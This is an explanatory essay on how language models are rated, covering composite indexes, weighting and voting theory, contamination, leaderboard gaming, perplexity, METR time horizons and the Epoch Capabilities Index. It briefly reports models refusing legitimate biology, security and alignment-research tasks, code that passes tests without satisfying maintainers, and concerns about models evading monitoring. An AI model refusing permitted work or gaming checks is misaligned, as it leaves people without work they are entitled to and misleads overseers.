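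The total can also rise while the score a user cares about falls. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 overall, two points more than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol. But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that it scored three points lower on the company's separate index for coding agents. It did much worse on a test of questions about code, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. A programmer who upgraded because of the higher total might have got a less useful model.

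### A ranking under different weights

When version 5 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and GPT-6 Astra was second with 57. Artificial Analysis gave both models' scores on the two science tests, so a reader can check how far the order depends on the weight of science. Terminal-Bench-Science has 60 per cent of the category and CritPt 40 per cent:

Opus 5.5: 0.6 × 59 + 0.4 × 61 = 59.8

GPT-6 Astra: 0.6 × 63 + 0.4 × 72 = 66.6

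Science is a quarter of the total, so each model's average on the other three categories is

(total − 0.25 × science score) ÷ 0.75

This gives 57.4 for Opus and 53.8 for Astra. With these two numbers per model, one can calculate the total for any weight of science, keeping the other categories in proportion:

| Weight of science | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.6 | 55.1 |
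| 25% (as published) | 58 | 57 |
| 40% | 58.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 58.6 | 60.2 |

The models tie when science has a weight of about 35 per cent. Because the published totals are whole numbers, the true lead could be anything from almost zero to almost two points, so the tie could fall anywhere between 25 and 42 per cent. Astra's CritPt score also comes from a run at high effort, while its total comes from the maximum setting. Even with these uncertainties, a modest and defensible change of weights puts the other model first.

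A different set of tests can also reverse the order. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index with 65 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra was second with 62. Kan and colleagues ranked Astra first on GDPx with 19.3 per cent and Fable second with 16.4.

Kan and colleagues published a second ranking because both models sometimes refuse tasks in biology, computer security and alignment (research on making AI behave as intended) for safety reasons. The second ranking leaves out those fields and gives partial credit for legal and financial tasks. OpenAI's models led both rankings. The team considers both defensible, since a refusal makes a model less useful but doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

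Artificial Analysis handles refusals differently. When it tested Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, it let the service pass refused requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and counted Opus's replies towards Fable's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on roughly 8 per cent of tasks, mostly science questions. If Opus solved half of these tasks, counting them all as failures would have lowered the score by about four points. A customer with the same setup would also get Opus's replies, so the combined score is fair for that customer, but it partly measures Opus.

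### What happened when the tests changed

Artificial Analysis has used nine versions of its index in 2026, and none of the tests it used in September 2025 remains in its original form. It changes the tests mainly because models become too good at them. When nearly every leading model answers nearly every question correctly, the differences between their scores are mostly chance.

Each revision changes the scoring scale. According to VentureBeat, the best models scored 50 or below when version 4.0 came out in January. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had recorded. Eight days later the same model scored 53, because the company had replaced several tests with harder ones. Raschka therefore stores the version and date with every score and shows old and new totals separately.

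A revision changes the ranking only if it affects some scores more than others, as happened in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Artificial Analysis said it performed similarly to the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the index. The next day, in version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, dropped a science test called GPQA Diamond and changed the weights, which put Astra four points ahead of Sol. Version 4.3, released a few days later, added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. Astra was then six points ahead of Sol and tied with Fable 5.1 for first place.

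The scores that Artificial Analysis published with version 4.3, and others in Artificial Analysis' article of 9 September, account for nearly all of the six points:

| Test | Astra's lead over Sol | Weight in version 4.3 | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, not guessing | 41 | 5% | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19.2 | 10% | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 4.5 (about 90 rating points) | 15% | 0.7 |
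| AutomationBench-AA | 8.5 | 5% | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |

The AA-Briefcase row assumes the company scaled the rating then as it does now. The rows add up to 5.9 points, so the remaining five tests, with 45 per cent of the weight, must have roughly cancelled out. A third of the lead came from how often each model guessed when it lacked a fact. Sol guessed 92 per cent of the time and Astra 51 per cent. This difference matters far more to someone who relies on the answers than to someone who checks every fact.

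The timing invites suspicion because Artificial Analysis changed its tests one day after a major new model had shown almost no progress on them, and the change made the model look better. The company says it had planned the changes for months and held them back to keep the index stable during major launches. Its reasons for the individual changes are sound, since GPQA Diamond no longer separated the best models. Still, evaluators who choose tests after seeing the results can't easily show that the results didn't influence them. They could avoid this doubt by announcing the date and contents of a revision in advance.

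Even a change of grader can change a score. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer model for checking answers on three tests and updated a fourth test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the gap between first and second place in October.

The October revision had a larger effect on the comparison between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5, where it scored 46 against the leader's 58. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released by its developer, Moonshot AI. The best model that people could download scored 32, which put it 26 points behind the leader.

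Two tests that were new in version 5 account for more than half of the 12 points. Kimi was 25 points behind Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a gap worth 3.75 points on the index. On FrontierCode 2.0 no open-weight model came closer than 18 points, which is worth at least 2.7 more. Developers of open-weight models may have tuned them for the older tests. Or the new tests may require abilities that these models lack, and the old tests may have been too easy to reveal the weakness. The gap on HLE-Diamond was wider still, at 31 points, although that test is a refined version of one already in the index. The distance between the two groups depends on the kind of work, so neither 3 points nor 12 is the true figure.

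### What voting theory proves

Some evaluators avoid the problem of units and spreads by using only the order of the models on each test. Each test then resembles a voter who ranks the candidates, and the evaluator has to turn many rankings into one. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the eighteenth century, when the Marquis de Condorcet found that majorities can contradict each other. Suppose three tests rank three models as follows:

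| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | A | B | C |
| Test 2 | B | C | A |
| Test 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tests, B beats model C on two, and C beats A on two. Whichever model the evaluator ranks first, another model beats it on most of the tests.

Averaging each model's positions always gives an order, or a tie, but the order can depend on models that have no chance of winning. Suppose A beats B on three of five tests. A's average position is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A comes first. Now a third model, C, enters. It comes last on the three tests that A won, and between B and A on the other two:

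| | Three tests | Two tests | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

B is now first, although neither A nor B has changed and C is last overall.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking. No such rule can have all three of these properties: if every voter prefers A to B, the overall ranking puts A above B; the order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two; and no single voter always decides the result.

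Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024) applied this theorem to benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They distinguish benchmarks that combine rankings, to which the theorem applies directly, from those that average scores, to which it doesn't. With averaged scores, adding model C doesn't change the averages of A and B, but the result depends on the scale of each test. Zhang and Hardt examined 11 benchmarks that combine rankings and 7 that average scores, and made changes that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as adding weak models or rescaling a task. The more the order of the models varied between a benchmark's tests, the more easily these changes altered the overall ranking.

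This result is a problem for evaluating general-purpose models, because an evaluator who wants to cover many uses will look for tests that differ from one another. But the theorem applies only to rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, and real tests often agree. If one model beats another on every test, any sensible rule ranks it higher.

The Intelligence Index averages scores, which makes it vulnerable to how each test is scaled. CritPt v2 has 70 physics questions, but the index uses only 40, leaving out 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. On the 40 questions, GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 11 points. If both solve all of the other 30, their scores on the full set would be 84.0 and 77.7 per cent, a lead of 6.3 points. Removing the easy questions therefore raised Astra's index score relative to Opus's by almost half a point, without adding any information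 about either model.

The index also contains one score that could depend on other models, because a new competitor can shift older models' AA-Briefcase ratings. Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses in the index when it adds a model, which keeps the total stable, so the rating on a model's page can later differ from the one in its total.

### When a score becomes a target

Once buyers pay attention to a number, sellers have a reason to raise it by any means available. In the 1980s, processor makers did this with the Dhrystone speed test. Mashey recalls that marketing staff asked engineers to add a processor instruction just to make Dhrystone run well. The program was also short and well known, so compilers could speed it up with shortcuts that would hardly ever help a real application. Hennessy and Patterson describe such tests as discredited for this reason.

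The nearest equivalent for language models is training on the test, which researchers call contamination. It can happen by accident. People post benchmark questions and answers online, and developers collect training text from the web. If a share m of the questions has leaked, the model has memorised all of those answers, and it would solve a share p of the others, then

score = m + (1 − m) × p

If a fifth of a test's questions have leaked, a model that answers all of those correctly and can solve 60 per cent of the rest scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68 per cent instead of 60. If the test has 10 per cent of the weight in the Intelligence Index, the extra 8 points add 0.8 to the model's index score, nearly as much as Opus 5.5's lead over Astra.

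A developer can also defeat a test without having seen its questions. Church and Alonso give the example of the Winograd schema. In one question, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the system has to identify who "they" are. Changing "feared" to "advocated" changes the answer. Researchers long believed that solving such questions would require general understanding. Systems eventually did well on them, but in ways unlikely to carry over to customers' work. Church and Alonso think evaluators should retire a test at that point, as SPEC did with programs that had become too easy or that manufacturers had learned to exploit.

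A company can improve its ranking on a public leaderboard by entering many times. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model on LM Arena, a site where people vote between two answers, and publish only the best rating. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Testing many versions and releasing the highest-rated one can raise a model's rating by chance alone. Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would gradually remove the part of the rating that was luck, but not the benefit of having chosen the version voters liked best. Whether that choice is cheating or ordinary product testing depends on how well the voters' taste matches what users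 need. The site's operators disputed several of the study's claims, replying that their policy on private testing was public, that any company could use it, and that they published ratings only for models that had been released.

Evaluators have responded to these problems by keeping questions or answers secret. The private share of the Intelligence Index rose from 20 per cent in version 4.1 to 40 in 4.2, 45 in 4.3 and 60 in 5. Secrecy makes accidental contamination much less likely, but a company can still train on tasks that resemble the hidden ones. When a model's weights aren't public, testers also have to send their questions to the developer's servers and depend on the developer not to keep the questions.

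When questions are private, outsiders also can't find errors in the answer key. Artificial Analysis partly addresses this for AA-Omniscience by publishing a sample of the questions, chosen so that models score similarly on the public and private sets. Readers can then judge whether the questions are good without being able to train a model on the private ones.

### The case for one number

Given these faults, evaluators could publish a table of separate results instead of a combined score, but SPEC's experience suggests that buyers wouldn't accept this, since even two numbers per machine were too many for them. Church and Alonso treat this as a constraint on evaluators. Most buyers won't read a long review, and they will use a flawed number if nobody gives them a sound one.

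There is evidence that they do. Hennessy and Patterson wrote in 2012 that Dhrystone was still the most widely quoted test for embedded processors (the small chips inside products such as washing machines), long after engineers had stopped trusting it. Church and Alonso find that people can easily show how language models have grown in size, but not how much better they have become for a typical customer. Size is a poor substitute because a larger model isn't always better. Without an index, a seller could also advertise whichever test its model won, and in October 2026 six different models could each have claimed first place.

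A composite index is harder to exploit than any one of its parts. To gain a single point on the Intelligence Index through HLE-Diamond alone, a developer would have to raise that score by ten points. Chance errors partly cancel out as well. If each of the nine tests had an independent standard error of 4 points, the standard error of the total would be

4 × √(sum of the squared weights) = 4 × √0.125 ≈ 1.4 points

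Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is therefore weak evidence that it is the better model, even for a reader who accepts every weight. Its 22-point lead over the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 is far larger than chance would explain. That lead is also unlikely to disappear under other reasonable weights, because a gap that large usually means that one model is better at most of the tests.

Artificial Analysis makes a modest version of this argument. It admits that the index has limitations and may not suit every use, but considers it more useful than any other single measure of language models. The company can't judge its own product impartially, but it publishes the weights and many of the separate scores, which made the recalculations above possible. It also publishes indexes for particular industries and abilities. Raschka uses the main index as a broad check on a new model, and warns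 that you can't tell from a difference in scores which design decision caused it.

Price is the number most often needed alongside a score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the leading model cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task in November. GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored eight points lower, cost roughly 94 cents per task, based on the company's estimate that it cost about 15 per cent as much as GPT-6 Astra.

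## Attempts to put quality on a common scale

Unlike a second, a point on a composite index has no fixed size. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 to 53 in eight days because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index. Researchers have therefore looked for scales of quality whose units stay the same when the tests change. They have tried measuring how well a model predicts text, how long a task it can complete, and its ability as estimated from many tests.

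### Perplexity

A tester can take a text that the model has never seen and record the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

The part inside the brackets is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64 and their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity, which is the inverse of the mean, is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

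Perplexity also measures how well a model can compress text. A program that uses the model's predictions can store a token of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits. The three tokens above take 1, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2 bits per token, which gives the same perplexity as before, 2² = 4.

Nobody has to write questions or grade answers to calculate perplexity, and almost any new text will do. But the result is an average per token, and model families divide text differently. Suppose two models each need 800 bits to store the same 1,000 bytes of English (a byte holds one English letter or space), but one tokenizer produces 1.6 times as many tokens:

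| | Tokens | Bits per token | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 400 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

The models predict the text equally well, but B's perplexity is less than half of A's because B spreads the same uncertainty over more tokens. Testers can correct for this by dividing by the length of the text instead:

bits per byte = −(Σ log₂ pᵢ) ÷ number of bytes

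Measuring loss per byte makes models comparable on the same text, but not on texts in different languages. In the usual encoding, a Hindi character takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter, so Hindi text spreads the same information over more bytes.

Perplexity also depends on the choice of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, point out that researchers usually report perplexity on one mixed collection, which hides how well a model predicts each kind of writing in it. Their benchmark measures perplexity separately on 546 kinds of English text and code.

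A lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better answers either. Suppose ten questions each have two possible answers. Model C gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on nine of them and 0.001 on the tenth, while model D gives it 0.45 every time. If each model picks the answer with the higher probability, C gets nine right and D gets none. But C's perplexity is 3.2 and D's is 2.2. C's one confident mistake adds more to the sum used to calculate perplexity than eight of D's narrow mistakes, and C's nine right answers also add to it because their probability was only 0.6.

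### A proposal to limit models by perplexity

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in November 2026 that AI companies should use perplexity to compare their models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes current methods as mostly using the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text. Pachocki proposed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they got better at understanding and monitoring AI. In an essay on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea of agreed limits.

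Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises. Assuming natural logarithms, they convert as follows:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
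| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Few people would guess from a rise of ten percentage points in a score that the later model could solve open problems in mathematics. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A lower perplexity suggests that the next model will be more capable, but it does not show what the model will be able to do.

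The figures also come from an early stage of a model's development. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Later they use reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and rewards outputs that score well. OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, so the figure doesn't reflect anything the model learns later. Mowshowitz notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models.

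Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, however, it has three drawbacks in Kaplan's view. The first is that it misses the effect of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal ability index, a version of the Epoch index described below. Two Chinese accounts, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), give these figures:

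| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. From Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score also rose, from 130 to 140, while the loss hardly changed.

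Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its model's log-perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. Suppose a developer trains a model to put 10 per cent of its probability on nonsense tokens, and blocks those tokens whenever the model runs. Every real token's probability falls by 10 per cent, so the log-perplexity rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A log-perplexity of 0.76 would become about 0.87, though customers would notice no difference. Somebody who used perplexity to advertise a model would want to lower it instead, and could do so by training the model on text resembling the test.

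The third objection is about safety. If companies limit only pretraining, Kaplan expects them to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Kaplan would also track a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

The two companies' figures aren't comparable because each measures loss on its own private code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's tokenizer uses more tokens per word. Its models would therefore seem closer to any limit set per token, as model B does in the example above. Bits per byte on a shared text would solve both problems, but someone would have to keep the text secret and run the test inside each company. Kaplan's reply mentions outside evaluators working inside the laboratories,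 according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

With open-weight models, anyone can run such a test. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured 19 reasoning models on web text, code and other material published after their training data ended, and corrected for their tokenizers. Ivanov then fitted a formula of this form:

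ability score = a + b × log-perplexity before later training + c × release date

Together, perplexity and date explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores on the Epoch index. But at the same perplexity, models still gained 6.9 points a year, about half of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight reasoning models. By this estimate, a buyer who looked only at perplexity would miss roughly half of the improvement, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

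### Time horizons

METR, which also found that code can pass tests without satisfying maintainers, measures a model's ability by how long tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish or fail a four-hour task in ten minutes, because the horizon measures the time people need, not the time the model spends.

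To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. A computer tries many values of h and b and keeps the pair that makes the observed results most probable. Suppose b is 1 and the model solved a one-hour task but failed a 16-hour one. With a horizon of four hours, the chance of both results is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With a horizon of one hour, it is 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47, so four hours fits better. METR uses many more than two tasks.

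The same curve gives the chance of success at other lengths. For a model with a four-hour horizon and b = 1:

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 64 hours | 6% |

Many users need a model to succeed more than half the time. Someone who wants success 99 per cent of the time would have to set t/h to 1/99, which limits a four-hour model to tasks of less than two and a half minutes. Few people who had to rely on its work without checking would call it a four-hour model.

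In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks whose answers a program can check. They found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. METR's earlier estimate, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, was a doubling every seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. The estimated growth rate rose partly because newer models improved faster and partly because METR had added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

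Long horizons are hard to measure precisely. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026). The interval was wide because the test had few very long tasks, METR had often guessed how long people would need for them, and the model solved most of the shorter ones. If 12 hours had been exact and horizons had then doubled every 3.6 months, the best model would have reached roughly 70 hours by November. METR reported 27 hours, but this doesn't show that progress slowed, because the tasks were different and the February estimate was so uncertain.

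Even the time people take on the same task varies. A programmer who knows a project well may finish in an hour what takes a newcomer all day. In the original analysis, METR averaged the times of the people who succeeded and treated the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the calculation under other assumptions. If the recorded times are all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

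The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of this analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. That ratio would change if the error grows with the length of the task. For example, METR may have found stronger programmers for its harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

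The choice of tasks is a larger problem for most users. METR tests work that matters for AI research, so a 27-hour horizon has little bearing on how well a model drafts a contract. Longer tasks also tend to require more specialised knowledge, so a model may fail one because it lacks that knowledge rather than because the task is long.

METR has tried to include work that is harder to score. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation, and were also improving on hard-to-score tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, however, that METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A time horizon is hard to calculate for such work because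 fitting the curve requires a clear success or failure on each task, and two competent people may disagree about a design.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. He calculates that at an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark horizons are extrapolated from scores on the Epoch index, not measured by METR, so part of the gap may be extrapolation error. The companies may also define success more strictly, or their employees may give models only the work that is awkward to do themselves. Still, a factor of 33 is far larger than the uncertainty about human times, and it suggests that results on tidy test tasks overstate what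 a model can do in an ordinary office.

### Ability scores from many tests

Psychologists who design exams have a method for comparing people who answered different questions. In item response theory, each question has a difficulty and each person an ability, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. Epoch AI, the organisation that gave models its own employees' work, uses the method with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that

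expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The formula has the same form as the one for votes on LM Arena, with a benchmark in place of the rival model. METR's curve also has this form, with C as the logarithm of the model's horizon and D as the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI estimates it from the models' scores.

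The following example shows how the method compares two models that never took the same test. Let a be 1 for both tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model L | 73% | 27% |
| Model M | 62% | not tested |
| Model N | not tested | 50% |

Solving the formula for the difference gives C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). If the difficulty of test 1 is set to zero, model L's 73 per cent on that test means an ability of about 1. Its 27 per cent on test 2 puts its ability 1 below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 2. Model M's 62 per cent on test 1 means an ability of about 0.5, and model N's 50 per cent on test 2 means an ability of 2. N is therefore the more capable model, despite its lower score.

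With real data the equations never fit perfectly, so a computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. The guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that this works even if most models haven't taken most tests. The method can also compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even though no useful test suits both. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has since led for much more than three months.

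To make the numbers easier to read, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These are some of its scores from mid-2026:

| Model | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 156.4–165.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 154.6–165.9 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.3 | 127.0–133.3 |

Any of the first four could be the best, because their intervals overlap. Some of the uncertainty is about how hard the hardest tests are, which shifts all four estimates together, so the differences between the models may be more certain than the overlap suggests. All four are clearly ahead of GPT-4o.

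### Why scores rise and fall together

Epoch AI's formula gives each model only one ability, which would make no sense if a model's score in mathematics revealed nothing about its score in coding. In fact the scores are closely related, and this is the best argument for rating models with a single number. Statisticians study such relations with factor models, which in the simplest case assume that

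score on a test = test's loading × model's factor + remainder

The loading describes how strongly the test depends on the common factor. If the remainders are small, the factor explains most of the variation in scores. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one component explained about 80 per cent of the variation between models on a set of standard benchmarks, and three together explained about 97 per cent.

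A large common factor can reflect something other than a general ability. Among children aged 6 to 16, reading scores and long-jump distances rise together because both improve with age. For language models, size could have the same effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, examined this possibility using results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models. When Kearns fitted an ordinary factor model, the dominant factor appeared to stand in for each language model's number of weights. Computer scientists' usual method, which extracts components from benchmark scores and uses them to predict other scores, had the same fault.

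Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several separate abilities, and those abilities influence its scores, with an allowance for measurement error. This removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better for its complexity than the ordinary factor model did. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the computer scientists' method. The result favours describing a language model by several abilities, at least when the models being compared differ greatly in size. The tests were parts of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, so a different collection might produce different abilities.

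Buyers usually choose among a few leading models, and there the scores may be much less closely related. Suppose each of two test scores is the model's general ability plus an independent remainder with a standard deviation of 5 points. If s is the standard deviation of ability among the models, then

correlation between the tests = s² ÷ (s² + 5²)

Among models of all sizes, s might be 20 points, which gives a correlation of 400 ÷ 425, or 0.94. Among the leading models, s might be only 3 points, which gives 9 ÷ 34, or 0.26. The tests are equally good in both cases, but among the leading models, a model's mathematics score is a poor guide to its coding score. The high correlation among models of all sizes is therefore no evidence that one number can rank the leaders.

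Results among leading models look more like the second case. Six models each led at least one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks but finished 17 points apart on work from Epoch's own office. These cases are too few to estimate the correlation, which would require scores for many leading models on the same tests.

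Fitting one ability to each model can even reverse a result. Take models A and B from the earlier example with coding and writing, and treat their scores as percentages of tasks solved. With a = 1 for both tests and a fit that minimises the squared errors in ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), the single abilities imply these scores:

| | Coding, actual | Coding, fitted | Writing, actual | Writing, fitted |
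|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 81% | 50% | 67% |
| Model B | 60% | 76% | 75% | 59% |

Model A gets the higher ability, so the formula has to rank it higher at everything. A writer who trusted the fitted scores would choose A, expecting an 8-point lead, when B is 25 points better. A second ability would fix this example, but then each model would have two scores and the writer would have to know which one to use.

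### Whether the units are equal

A thermometer can show that today's rise in temperature was twice yesterday's, because a degree is always the same size. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units of constant size. A higher score usually means a more capable model, but a one-point gain may be a small improvement at one end of the scale and a very large one at the other.

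Claims about the pace of progress depend on the choice of scale. Epoch AI reports that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons show an acceleration of 40 per cent in October of that year. It considers the two results consistent. But if four successive models score 1, 2, 3 and 4, progress is steady, whereas replacing each score x with 2^x gives 2, 4, 8 and 16, and progress accelerates. The order of the models is the same, and no test result favours one set of scores over the other.

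Each scale does have a unit in a narrower sense. If a test has a = 1, one more unit of C (before Epoch AI rescales it) always multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. An hour of a skilled person's time is the same length at any point on METR's scale, and a bit is always the same amount of information. But these definitions don't make equal steps equally useful. Doubling the horizon from one hour to two may change little for a company whose jobs all take a day, while doubling it from six hours to twelve could let the company hand half of those jobs to the model.

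Customers can therefore use the scales for quite different decisions:

| Scale | What it measures | What a customer can use it for | What a customer still won't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity or bits per byte | How well a model predicts a chosen text, usually before later training | Judging progress in pretraining within one model family | Whether the finished assistant follows instructions |
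| Time horizon | The length of mostly software task that a model completes half the time | Estimating how large a programming job to try | Whether an unchecked result is safe to use, or how good the model is at other work |
| ECI | A model's overall position on many benchmarks | Telling a much stronger model from a weaker one | Which of two leading models suits a particular workload |

Speed and price are separate from all three. Epoch AI gives each model one ECI score regardless of effort setting, so the table lists GPT-5.5 at 158.63 for both low and extra high effort. A lower setting can reduce quality, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, so a customer who pays for the quick setting may not get the quality that the model's single score suggests.
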